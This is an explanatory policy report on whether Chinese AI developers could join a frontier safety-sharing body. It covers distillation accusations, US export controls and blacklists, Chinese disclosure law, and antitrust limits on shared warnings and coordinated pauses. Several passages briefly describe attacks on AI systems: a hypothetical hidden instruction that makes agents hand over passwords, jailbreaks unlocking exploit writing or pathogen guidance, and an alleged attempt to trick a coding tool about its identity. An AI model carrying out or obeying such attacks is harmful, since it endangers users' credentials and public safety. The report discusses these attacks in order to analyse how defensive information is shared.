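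In his June testimony, Meserole added that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that hackers linked to their governments could then use the resulting models against the United States. If the rivals also released those models openly, criminals everywhere could use them.

American companies also have a commercial motive. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation was costing American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies judging whether a Chinese applicant is safe to admit would therefore also benefit from keeping a cheaper competitor out, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

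The US government made the accusations official in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it, which is a weaker charge than saying the government knew about it or directed it.

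The agencies said in the advisory that the companies bought American subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and got around regional blocks by sending requests through grey-market intermediaries called "transfer stations". They accused Moonshot of using a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that had attracted so much attention in July. MiniMax, they said, had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

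The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and combine intelligence across companies to spot campaigns spread over several services. These measures would not work for long if the suspects belonged to a safety body that shared this intelligence. A member that learned which patterns raised suspicion could change its behaviour, and one that knew how American companies were altering their answers could filter out the altered ones.

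On 9 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson said that distillation was a neutral and common technique, that American companies used it too, and that some had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears.

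The commerce ministry is right that American companies use distillation, and the three agencies called it a legitimate technique. But the comparison with American use of Chinese models is limited, because those models are mostly open, and training on them would count as authorised under the Forum's definition if the licence permitted it. The American complaint is about getting around blocks and breaking terms of service. In Xinhua's account, the ministry defended the technique in general and didn't answer the specific claims about the six companies. It said that China was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States on equal terms, and noted that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments.

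The six named companies include most of the Chinese developers that a frontier safety body would want as members. Two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, had signed the Seoul commitments. Even if every accusation were false, American members would probably hesitate to discuss their own weaknesses in front of these companies. Sharing in the Forum is voluntary, so admitting one of the six could lead existing members to tell each other less, and the Forum might lose more safety information than it gained.

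Companies may also face pressure to involve government more, which would make it even harder to include a Chinese member. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank focused on national security, welcomed the companies' cooperation but argued that it needed more explicit government oversight. It called for the Trump administration to speed up its plan for an AI information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. American companies could hardly bring a Chinese competitor into that centre.

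Advocates of admission can reply that keeping Chinese companies out hasn't stopped distillation. A body could require companies to promise not to distil before they join, and members would then have something to lose by breaking that promise. The promise would be more useful if others could check whether companies kept it. Bucknall and colleagues mention research on verifying whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, which might eventually make this possible. Until then, a body could invite Chinese companies to help write standards but exclude them from discussions of distillation.

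### A discovery that went to Washington first

Companies may not be willing to share some findings with a rival at all. On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, though they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

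The US government then briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. So an allied government got a confidential briefing, while Chinese companies could learn only what the public did. Telling governments first is in line with the Frontier Model Forum's May brief on incident reporting (2026), which described how a developer might choose to tell a government agency about a new capability before anyone required it to.

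It is understandable that the companies withheld the details. Someone who knew how to exploit the weaknesses might be able to read other people's secrets, which would be useful to a government. A Chinese company that made the same discovery would probably tell the Chinese government before it told OpenAI. Joining a shared safety body is unlikely to make companies in either country tell a foreign rival before their own government, because the finding is valuable to spies as well as to defenders.

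The public statement still contained a useful warning. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027. A bank in Shanghai can also start moving to stronger cryptography without knowing how the models found the flaws. But it can't know which of its systems to change first unless someone tells it which algorithms are affected.

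## Do export controls forbid sharing safety information with a rival's company?

US export controls do not impose a general ban on American companies sharing safety information with Chinese ones, but they require a licence before certain knowledge can go to certain companies. An American developer can send a published paper on jailbreaks to anyone in China, even a company on a government blacklist. It could probably also send an unpublished draft to a Chinese developer that is not blacklisted. Sending the draft to Zhipu, which is blacklisted, would probably require a licence, and the government would probably refuse to grant one.

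The rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which a Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers. They cover nearly all American commercial goods, software and technical knowledge, though most of these can go to most countries without a licence. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so companies' lawyers tend to be careful. To find out whether it needs a licence, a company has to answer five questions:

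1. Is the information "technology" or software at all?
2. Has someone published it, or does it come from fundamental research? If so, the rules don't apply.
3. How do the rules classify it?
4. Does the recipient, its owner or its country face restrictions?
5. If the company needs a licence, can it get one?

### What information the rules cover

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines technology to include any information, written down or not, that is "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests easily fits this definition, but a suspected hacker's name doesn't, because nobody needs it to build or run anything.

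A jailbreak is harder to classify. A developer can build and run a model without knowing the jailbreak, but may need the exact prompt to develop and test a fix. A cautious lawyer would probably treat the prompt as technology and certainly treat the code for an automated test as software.

Whether export rules cover a piece of information therefore has little to do with how dangerous it is. The rules may not cover the Frontier Model Forum's lists of suspected attackers, which are among the riskiest things to show a Chinese member. They do cover a method for making models resist hijacking, which is probably one of the safest things to share.

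The second question, whether the information is published, matters most for safety work. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the rules don't cover unclassified technology or software once somebody has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This can be through open subscriptions, public libraries, public websites or conferences that anyone interested can attend. There are narrow exceptions, such as some encryption software. Sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers also counts as publishing it, if the author intends it to become public once accepted.

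A report that circulates only among a body's members does not count as published, however many members there are, because they have agreed not to pass it on. It therefore remains subject to export controls.

The next section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) excludes knowledge from fundamental research from the rules if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they haven't accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A company laboratory can qualify, so a Google researcher working on an ordinary academic paper about AI safety could discuss the results with a colleague in Beijing before the paper came out.

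Warnings under the Forum's information-sharing agreement would usually fail this test, since the agreement keeps them among member firms. The case is less clear if a company plans to publish a flaw in three months, after everyone has had time to fix it, because the plan to publish counts in favour of the exclusion but the agreed secrecy counts against it. A company that wanted certainty could ask BIS, which has a procedure for answering such questions.

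If neither exclusion applies, the company has to classify the information. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with its own code. Everything else the rules cover falls into a category called EAR99, and most EAR99 items can go to China without a licence.

In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export-control code, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the code on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A report about a model's flaws is much less sensitive than the weights, so it would be odd if the report needed a code when the weights have none.

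The closest match on the current list may be the entry for technology used to develop intrusion software, which covers some hacking tools. It exempts vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. But the exemption only removes a warning from that entry. The warning can still be EAR99 technology, which matters a great deal if the recipient is on the Entity List.

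### Which Chinese companies are on which list

News reports call several different American lists "blacklists", and their effects on a safety body would be very different:

| List | Department | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Sending the company goods, software or technology without a licence |
| Specially Designated Nationals list | Treasury | Almost all dealings with the company, including payments; it also freezes the company's American assets |
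| Chinese military companies list | Defense | The department's own contracts with the company |

Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The Commerce Department said it had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Exporters need a licence to send Zhipu any item subject to the export rules, including EAR99 technology, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, which also develop large models, have been on the list since 2019.

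DeepSeek came close to joining them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved blacklisting it and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, dates the panel's approval to 2025. If the report is right, DeepSeek's legal position depends on US-China relations and could change even if DeepSeek does nothing new.

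On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, over the risk of advanced chips being diverted. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes licence requirements for the subsidiary and six companies linked to the chip buyer Megaspeed. Listing the subsidiary does not list Alibaba itself, the parent company that develops the Qwen models.

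The Pentagon added Alibaba itself to its list in June, along with several other large Chinese technology companies, as Frontado reported in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026). Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected being described as military companies, and that Chinese technology companies feared damage to their reputations and tougher sanctions later.

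Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has been unable to sign new contracts with companies on its list, and a wider ban on buying their products indirectly begins a year later. Private American companies can still work with listed companies. The Forum could therefore admit Alibaba without breaking that law, though members that sell AI to the department might choose not to sit on a board with it. A body that turned Alibaba away shouldn't claim that the list required it.

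Treasury sanctions would be much more serious than the Entity List. If Treasury put Zhipu on its main sanctions list, the Forum could hardly accept a membership fee from it. The Entity List doesn't prevent the Forum from taking the fee, because it restricts what American companies send to a listed company but doesn't bar them from doing business with it.

### The 50% ownership rule

The Entity List has historically applied only to the companies it names, while Treasury's sanctions also cover companies that sanctioned parties own, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains. BIS tried to close that gap on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed parties. The stakes of several listed owners were added together to reach the 50%, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension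 of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension applies to companies in every country, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then moved the end date to 10 January 2027.

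While the rule is suspended, an unlisted subsidiary of Zhipu doesn't need the same licence as its parent, but it will if BIS lets the suspension lapse. The rule extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries, not to its owners, so it would not restrict Alibaba because of Apex.

However, a safety body couldn't use the suspension to send information to Zhipu through a subsidiary. An American company that knows the subsidiary will pass a report on to Zhipu is itself sending the report to Zhipu. Any body with Chinese members would therefore need to know who owns them and where their information goes.

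### Why joining is different from receiving

The Entity List doesn't stop a listed company from paying a fee, sitting on a committee or voting on a budget, because none of these transfers technology. An export happens when controlled knowledge reaches the company, even in a meeting room in San Francisco.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the deemed export rule in section 734.13, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an American engineer explains a controlled method to a Chinese visitor, the law treats the explanation as an export to China. The rule also affects existing members, because American AI companies employ many foreign nationals, though permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

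Releasing EAR99 technology to a foreign national in the United States, known as a deemed export, rarely requires a licence, even when the recipient is Chinese. But when a Zhipu employee attends a meeting on Zhipu's behalf, anything they learn goes to a company on the Entity List, so their nationality hardly matters.

The meeting also has to reveal technical information to count as a "release". When BIS revised its definition of the term in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. A Zhipu representative who watched a hijacked AI agent send a phishing email might learn that the attack works without learning how to carry it out or prevent it, though showing the prompt on a slide would be riskier.

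A listed company could therefore join the Forum, but could hardly take part as a full member. It might have to leave during technical briefings, and could struggle to vote sensibly on how to respond to a flaw it wasn't allowed to examine. BIS has a separate authorisation for some work on technical standards, which lets listed companies take part more freely in that work.

American export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so the Chinese company Zhipu could report a flaw to OpenAI without an American licence. OpenAI could thank Zhipu and fix the flaw, but replying with an unpublished explanation of why the flaw existed could be an export.

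### One report before and after publication

Suppose an American developer discovers that a kind of hidden instruction makes AI agents from several companies hand over passwords. It writes a report containing the prompt, a training method that fixes the weakness, and code for testing the fix. It shares the report in confidence with a safety body and wants to send a copy to Zhipu. Later it publishes the whole report on its website.

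| Question | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Is it technology or software? | Yes for the training method and the code; arguable for the prompt | No change |
| Is it published or fundamental research? | Probably not, because members must keep it secret | Yes, so the rules stop applying |
| How do the rules classify it? | Probably EAR99 | Irrelevant |
| Does the recipient face restrictions? | Yes: Zhipu is on the Entity List, so even EAR99 technology needs a licence | Irrelevant |
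| Can the developer get a licence? | Probably not, given the presumption of denial | It doesn't need one |

If the recipient were a Chinese developer that isn't on the Entity List, the answer would change at the fourth question. The American developer could probably send the unpublished report without a licence, unless it knew of a prohibited use, such as work for Chinese military intelligence. Admitting an unlisted Chinese company is therefore far easier legally than admitting Zhipu.

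Publishing the report solves the legal problem, but criminals can read it too. If a body delayed publication until its other members had fixed the flaw, Zhipu's users would be exposed in the meantime. The body could also publish the repair and keep the attack secret, though a skilled attacker might work out the attack from the repair. The exclusion covers only what the developer has published. If Zhipu asked a follow-up question and the answer required unpublished details, the developer would have to go through the five questions again.

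BIS reviews licence applications for Zhipu with a presumption of denial, but it could still approve a specific warning that the US government wanted Zhipu to have. The government might want this if a flaw put American users of Zhipu's models at risk. But attackers might already be using the flaw by the time BIS decided.

### The Anthropic order and the fight over model access

The Commerce Department first applied export controls to a finished AI model in June, with the order that froze Anthropic's models. It began with an American company's warning to senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards, according to public reports that Mayer Brown summarised. The jailbreak gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

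On 12 June 2026 the department responded with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The letter covered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

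Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to do this, mainly on two points. The first is whether a model counts as technology under the rules. Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter didn't identify any controlled product that someone would need Anthropic's models to develop, produce or use. The second is whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. BIS had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

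The government can argue that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that they exist to control technology like frontier models. Loveless sets out this view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and describes stopping access before arguing about the technical merits as the conservative course. The government could also argue that the risk of distillation makes giving access to a model effectively the same as releasing it.

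Harvard Law Review found the distillation argument weak. The deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though a programmer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code. If that possibility doesn't count as a release, the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't either. The comparison is a good one legally, but it understates the practical threat of distillation, given what American agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing.

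Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on it. With the order lifted and 4E091 removed, the published rules don't appear to control model weights or model access specifically. But unpublished weights can still be EAR99 technology, so sending them to Zhipu would need a licence.

Most of this dispute concerns access to models, but a safety body would usually share reports. Emailing a controlled technical document to China is undisputedly an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual outputs might themselves count as technology if someone needs them to develop a controlled item. On that view, export controls might cover the working exploit code that a jailbreak prompt produced but not the prompt itself. Companies often attach such outputs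 to show that a jailbreak is real, so it would be sensible to remove them before sending a Forum warning to China.

The order also showed how quickly a legal arrangement can become illegal. BIS has often used "is informed" letters for chips, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) noted that BIS sent them to Nvidia about sales to China as recently as 2025. The government used to aim these letters at exports to particular companies or countries, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. If BIS disliked a plan to share warnings with DeepSeek, it could write to the American members and impose a licence requirement without first adding DeepSeek to any list. The members could challenge the letter, but would probably stop sharing while they did.

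### Shared computing power

A body that also lent its members computing power would face another rule. On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips for overseas data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop these companies from using American chips remotely to train advanced models.

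The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together the computing power across linked data centres and applies the threshold to what the centre provides to all such companies. A data centre that already exceeded the threshold when the rule appeared has 90 days to get a licence.

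A small cluster for testing safeguards would probably stay below that limit. But if the body rented it from a large provider in Singapore that already served Chinese customers, the provider might be over the limit anyway. A cluster in the United States would avoid this particular rule, which concerns chips in overseas data centres. The rule doesn't cover reports, warnings or safety standards, so it shouldn't stop the body from sharing them with Chinese companies.

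### What Chinese law adds

A Chinese company would also have to follow its own government's rules. China requires licences to export certain technologies, which since 2020 have included some kinds of AI, such as personalised recommendation and some language technology. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies also need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. A report that included logs of attacks on a Chinese power company might well need an assessment, though a general description of the attacks would be easier to send.

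The Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities are stricter. Since 2021 they have barred companies and individuals from disclosing unpublished flaws in network products to any foreign organisation except the product's provider. Zhipu could therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but it couldn't tell the whole Forum until the flaw was public. It isn't clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product. If it does, a Chinese member might be able to warn each affected developer separately, but not through the body's shared channel. The Chinese government can also demand information from companies, which raises a different problem.

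Chinese developers may soon have less to publish. MacCarthy wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back* (July 2026) that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He argued that Chinese leaders feared the United States could use those models to attack Chinese networks, much as American officials feared the reverse. Chinese authorities had also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws. If Beijing treats its best models as strategic assets, Chinese companies will probably need permission to discuss those models' weaknesses with foreigners.

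China also has blacklists. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American organisations, and barred 11 others from trading with China or making new investments there. The two lists mainly targeted defence and drone companies, not AI developers. China has suspended both sets of measures, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspensions for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). These suspensions end at about the same time as the American suspension of the 50% rule. A safety body planning to admit a Chinese company would do well to wait and see what both governments do in January.

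China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 creates the hardest conflict. It forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies, and lets a company harmed by a violation sue in a Chinese court. If a body expelled Zhipu because it was on the Entity List, Zhipu might try to sue the members. Microsoft, which has staff and business in China, would have more to lose than a company with no presence there. A Chinese member such as Alibaba would be in an even worse position if it had voted for the expulsion.

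It is unsettled whether obeying an American licence requirement counts as carrying out such a measure, and much would depend on how the Chinese authorities wanted to use the law. A body could reduce the risk by letting every member withhold whatever its own country's law bars it from sending, rather than excluding listed companies by name. An American member could then withhold an unpublished report from Zhipu without the body itself imposing an American sanction, and a Chinese member could likewise withhold one from OpenAI.

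## What does antitrust law let competing members tell each other?

American antitrust law generally lets competing AI companies tell each other about flaws, attacks and test results, and write safety standards together. Telling each other when they plan to release a model is much riskier, and an agreement to slow down may be illegal however good the reasons. The members' nationality makes little difference to these rules. But a body with a Chinese member could lose some of the legal protections that American companies have when they work together, and Chinese competition law would become more relevant.

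### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", including trade with foreign countries. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests.

Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output usually fall into this group, and executives who make them can go to prison for up to ten years. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies both tests to frontier AI companies and expects that courts would judge most safety work under the rule of reason and would probably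 allow it.

Either way, section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A company that decides on its own to delay a model hasn't broken it, even if its competitors then do the same. But an agreement doesn't have to be written or secret to count.

A safety body can't easily defend an agreement by arguing that the public would be safer if its members competed less. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A safety body can still argue that sharing information about a flaw improves every member's product, which counts as a benefit to competition.

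The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general all enforce these rules. Customers and competitors can also sue, and they recover three times their losses if they win. A safety body could therefore be taken to court even if the White House fully supports it.

### Safety activities from least to most risky

Felstead doesn't put the activities in a single order, but his analysis suggests roughly this one:

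| Activity | Likely test | Main danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing open standards | Rule of reason | Members write rules that suit their own products | Low |
| Reporting flaws and incidents | Rule of reason | Reports reveal commercial plans | Low |
| Testing models together | Rule of reason | Testers see a competitor's unreleased product | Low to moderate |
| Exchanging release plans | Rule of reason, unless it reveals a hidden agreement | Companies stop racing each other to market | High |
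| Agreeing to pause | Possibly per se illegal | The pause limits output | Highest |

Standards usually cause antitrust trouble when somebody rigs them. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. The court refused to treat this as ordinary lobbying and let a jury's verdict against the steel conduit makers stand. An AI body could run into the same problem if developers of closed models wrote a standard that no open model could meet and had only weak safety reasons for it.

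A flaw report is fairly safe under antitrust law if it covers only the flaw. The recipient needs to know how an attack works and how to stop it, but not which customer suffered it or what the developer will charge for the repaired product. Warnings about distillation need more care. OpenAI can tell Google that a group of accounts looks suspicious, and Google can then decide for itself whether to block them. But if the two companies agreed not to serve a particular customer, that would be a boycott.

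In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. That is a guess, and trade secrets would explain it just as well. But testing a competitor's unreleased model does reveal what the competitor is about to sell and roughly when. An independent tester could avoid most of this disclosure by giving each developer detailed results only for its own models.

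Sharing release plans is dangerous because companies can use them to coordinate without promising each other anything. If Google knew that OpenAI would launch nothing before March, it could delay its own launch. A body that tests models before release, as Hassabis proposed, will learn some launch dates. Its staff would have to keep those dates from the other members.

Some agreements that sound responsible would be worse still. Felstead gives the example of two companies that promise not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they can keep funding safety research. That is price fixing, even if the money does go to safety research. If the companies agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating safety work, they would be dividing up the market.

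### Why a pause can look like a limit on output

An AI company's output includes new and better models. If competitors agree to stop developing them, customers have less to choose from, much as they would if car makers agreed to stop producing new cars. Felstead explains the problem using a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and on similar models and notify the other developers, who would pause similar work too. Everyone would resume once they had studied the danger and met certain safety thresholds.

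The legal risk depends on who decides that the others must stop. Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Companies promise nothing, but face public pressure to pause. Felstead sees little risk here, since there is no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement.** Companies sign a contract to pause when a competitor's model fails. A court could well treat this as a per se illegal limit on output.
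- **A mutual auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to stop when the auditor tells it to. Competitors' promises still depend on each other's results, so the risk remains. Objective tests and an independent auditor would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- **A legal requirement.** A law or regulation orders the companies to pause. Obeying it would not break antitrust law.

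The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would most resemble the mutual auditor if its members gave it power over model releases. Supporters could compare it to a sports league, where teams have to agree on some rules before they have anything to sell. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning for college football in 1984 but still struck down the NCAA's limits on televised games. The comparison would fit AI companies poorly, because they already sell models without agreeing on when to release them.

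Government encouragement isn't the same as a legal requirement. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even though they said officials had known about the programme and gone along with it. Companies that announce a voluntary commitment with the White House would therefore have little protection if they used it to agree on a slowdown.

OpenAI made a related promise years ago in its charter, which commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist another company without that company's consent. With that consent, the two companies might have an illegal agreement. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that this situation may never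 arise.

### Existing protections and their gaps

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out a contract for joint research, testing or the exchange of research information. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, anyone who sues them can normally recover only actual losses instead of triple that amount.

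Felstead thinks designing attack tests together or exchanging benchmarks would probably qualify. An agreement to pause might not, because Congress excluded agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of members' products. He proposes an amendment that would allow temporary pauses, open to review, in response to specific dangers such as a newly discovered vulnerability.

The Act also protects organisations that write voluntary standards, but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. A closed group of six large developers would find it hard to meet these requirements, and harder if it turned companies away because of their nationality.

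Foreign companies can take part in a protected research venture. Congress was stricter about joint production. There, the limit on damages applies only if the main facilities are in the United States and any foreign members come from countries that treat American companies equally in such ventures. These conditions should rarely matter, since most safety work is research, but they would matter more for a body that produced and sold testing software with a Chinese member.

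#### Asking the Justice Department first

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, reply that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. In 2000 it used this procedure to clear a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research group, for energy companies to share information about cyber threats.

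A favourable letter describes only the department's current intentions. The department can still change its mind later, customers can still sue, and the letter covers only the plan the companies described. If the Frontier Model Forum got a letter for six American members and then admitted Alibaba, it would be sensible to ask again. Felstead saw no legal barrier to AI companies requesting a review, and suggested that they hadn't because they would be more exposed than before if the department declined to state its intentions.

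#### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The strongest existing protection for warnings is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It exempts "private entities" from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences, or help each other deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. Warnings about stolen model weights or hijacked agents should fit this exemption. A warning about a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is harder to fit, because the jailbreak may not threaten any computer system.

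Companies can't use the exemption to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange plans for future competition. So it might let a company warn competitors about a weakness in an unreleased model, but not tell them the launch date.

The exemption also depends on who the members are. Congress excluded any "foreign power," as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines the term, from the definition of a private entity. The term covers foreign governments and any entity that a foreign government directs and controls. A Chinese company isn't automatically a foreign power, but a state-controlled developer would probably be one. Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies with varying amounts of state investment. A minority stake alone wouldn't prove direction and control, so a court would have to look at how each company worked.

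If a member did turn out to be a foreign power, exchanges with it would lose the exemption, but that would not make them illegal. A court would judge them under the ordinary antitrust rules and would probably allow a technical warning. But companies want an exemption so that they don't have to find this out in court.

Companies also can no longer count on the Act staying in force. Congress let it expire at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and early in 2026 extended it only until 30 September. A body that wants to rely on the Act after that date needs to check that Congress has renewed it. If the Act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected.

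#### The missing guidelines

For more than two decades, companies could also consult the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, or a joint research project if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. The 20% limit would have been of little use to the leading AI companies, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse larger collaborations.

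The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into what new guidance on collaborations should contain. Companies have had no clear replacement, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in November.

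Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024. By September 2026 the companies wanted something much bigger.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to coordinate on slowing development of more capable models. He wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

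Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. Their only claim is that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

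*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge", whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up. They concede that the effect hasn't yet shown up in the products, because the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop.

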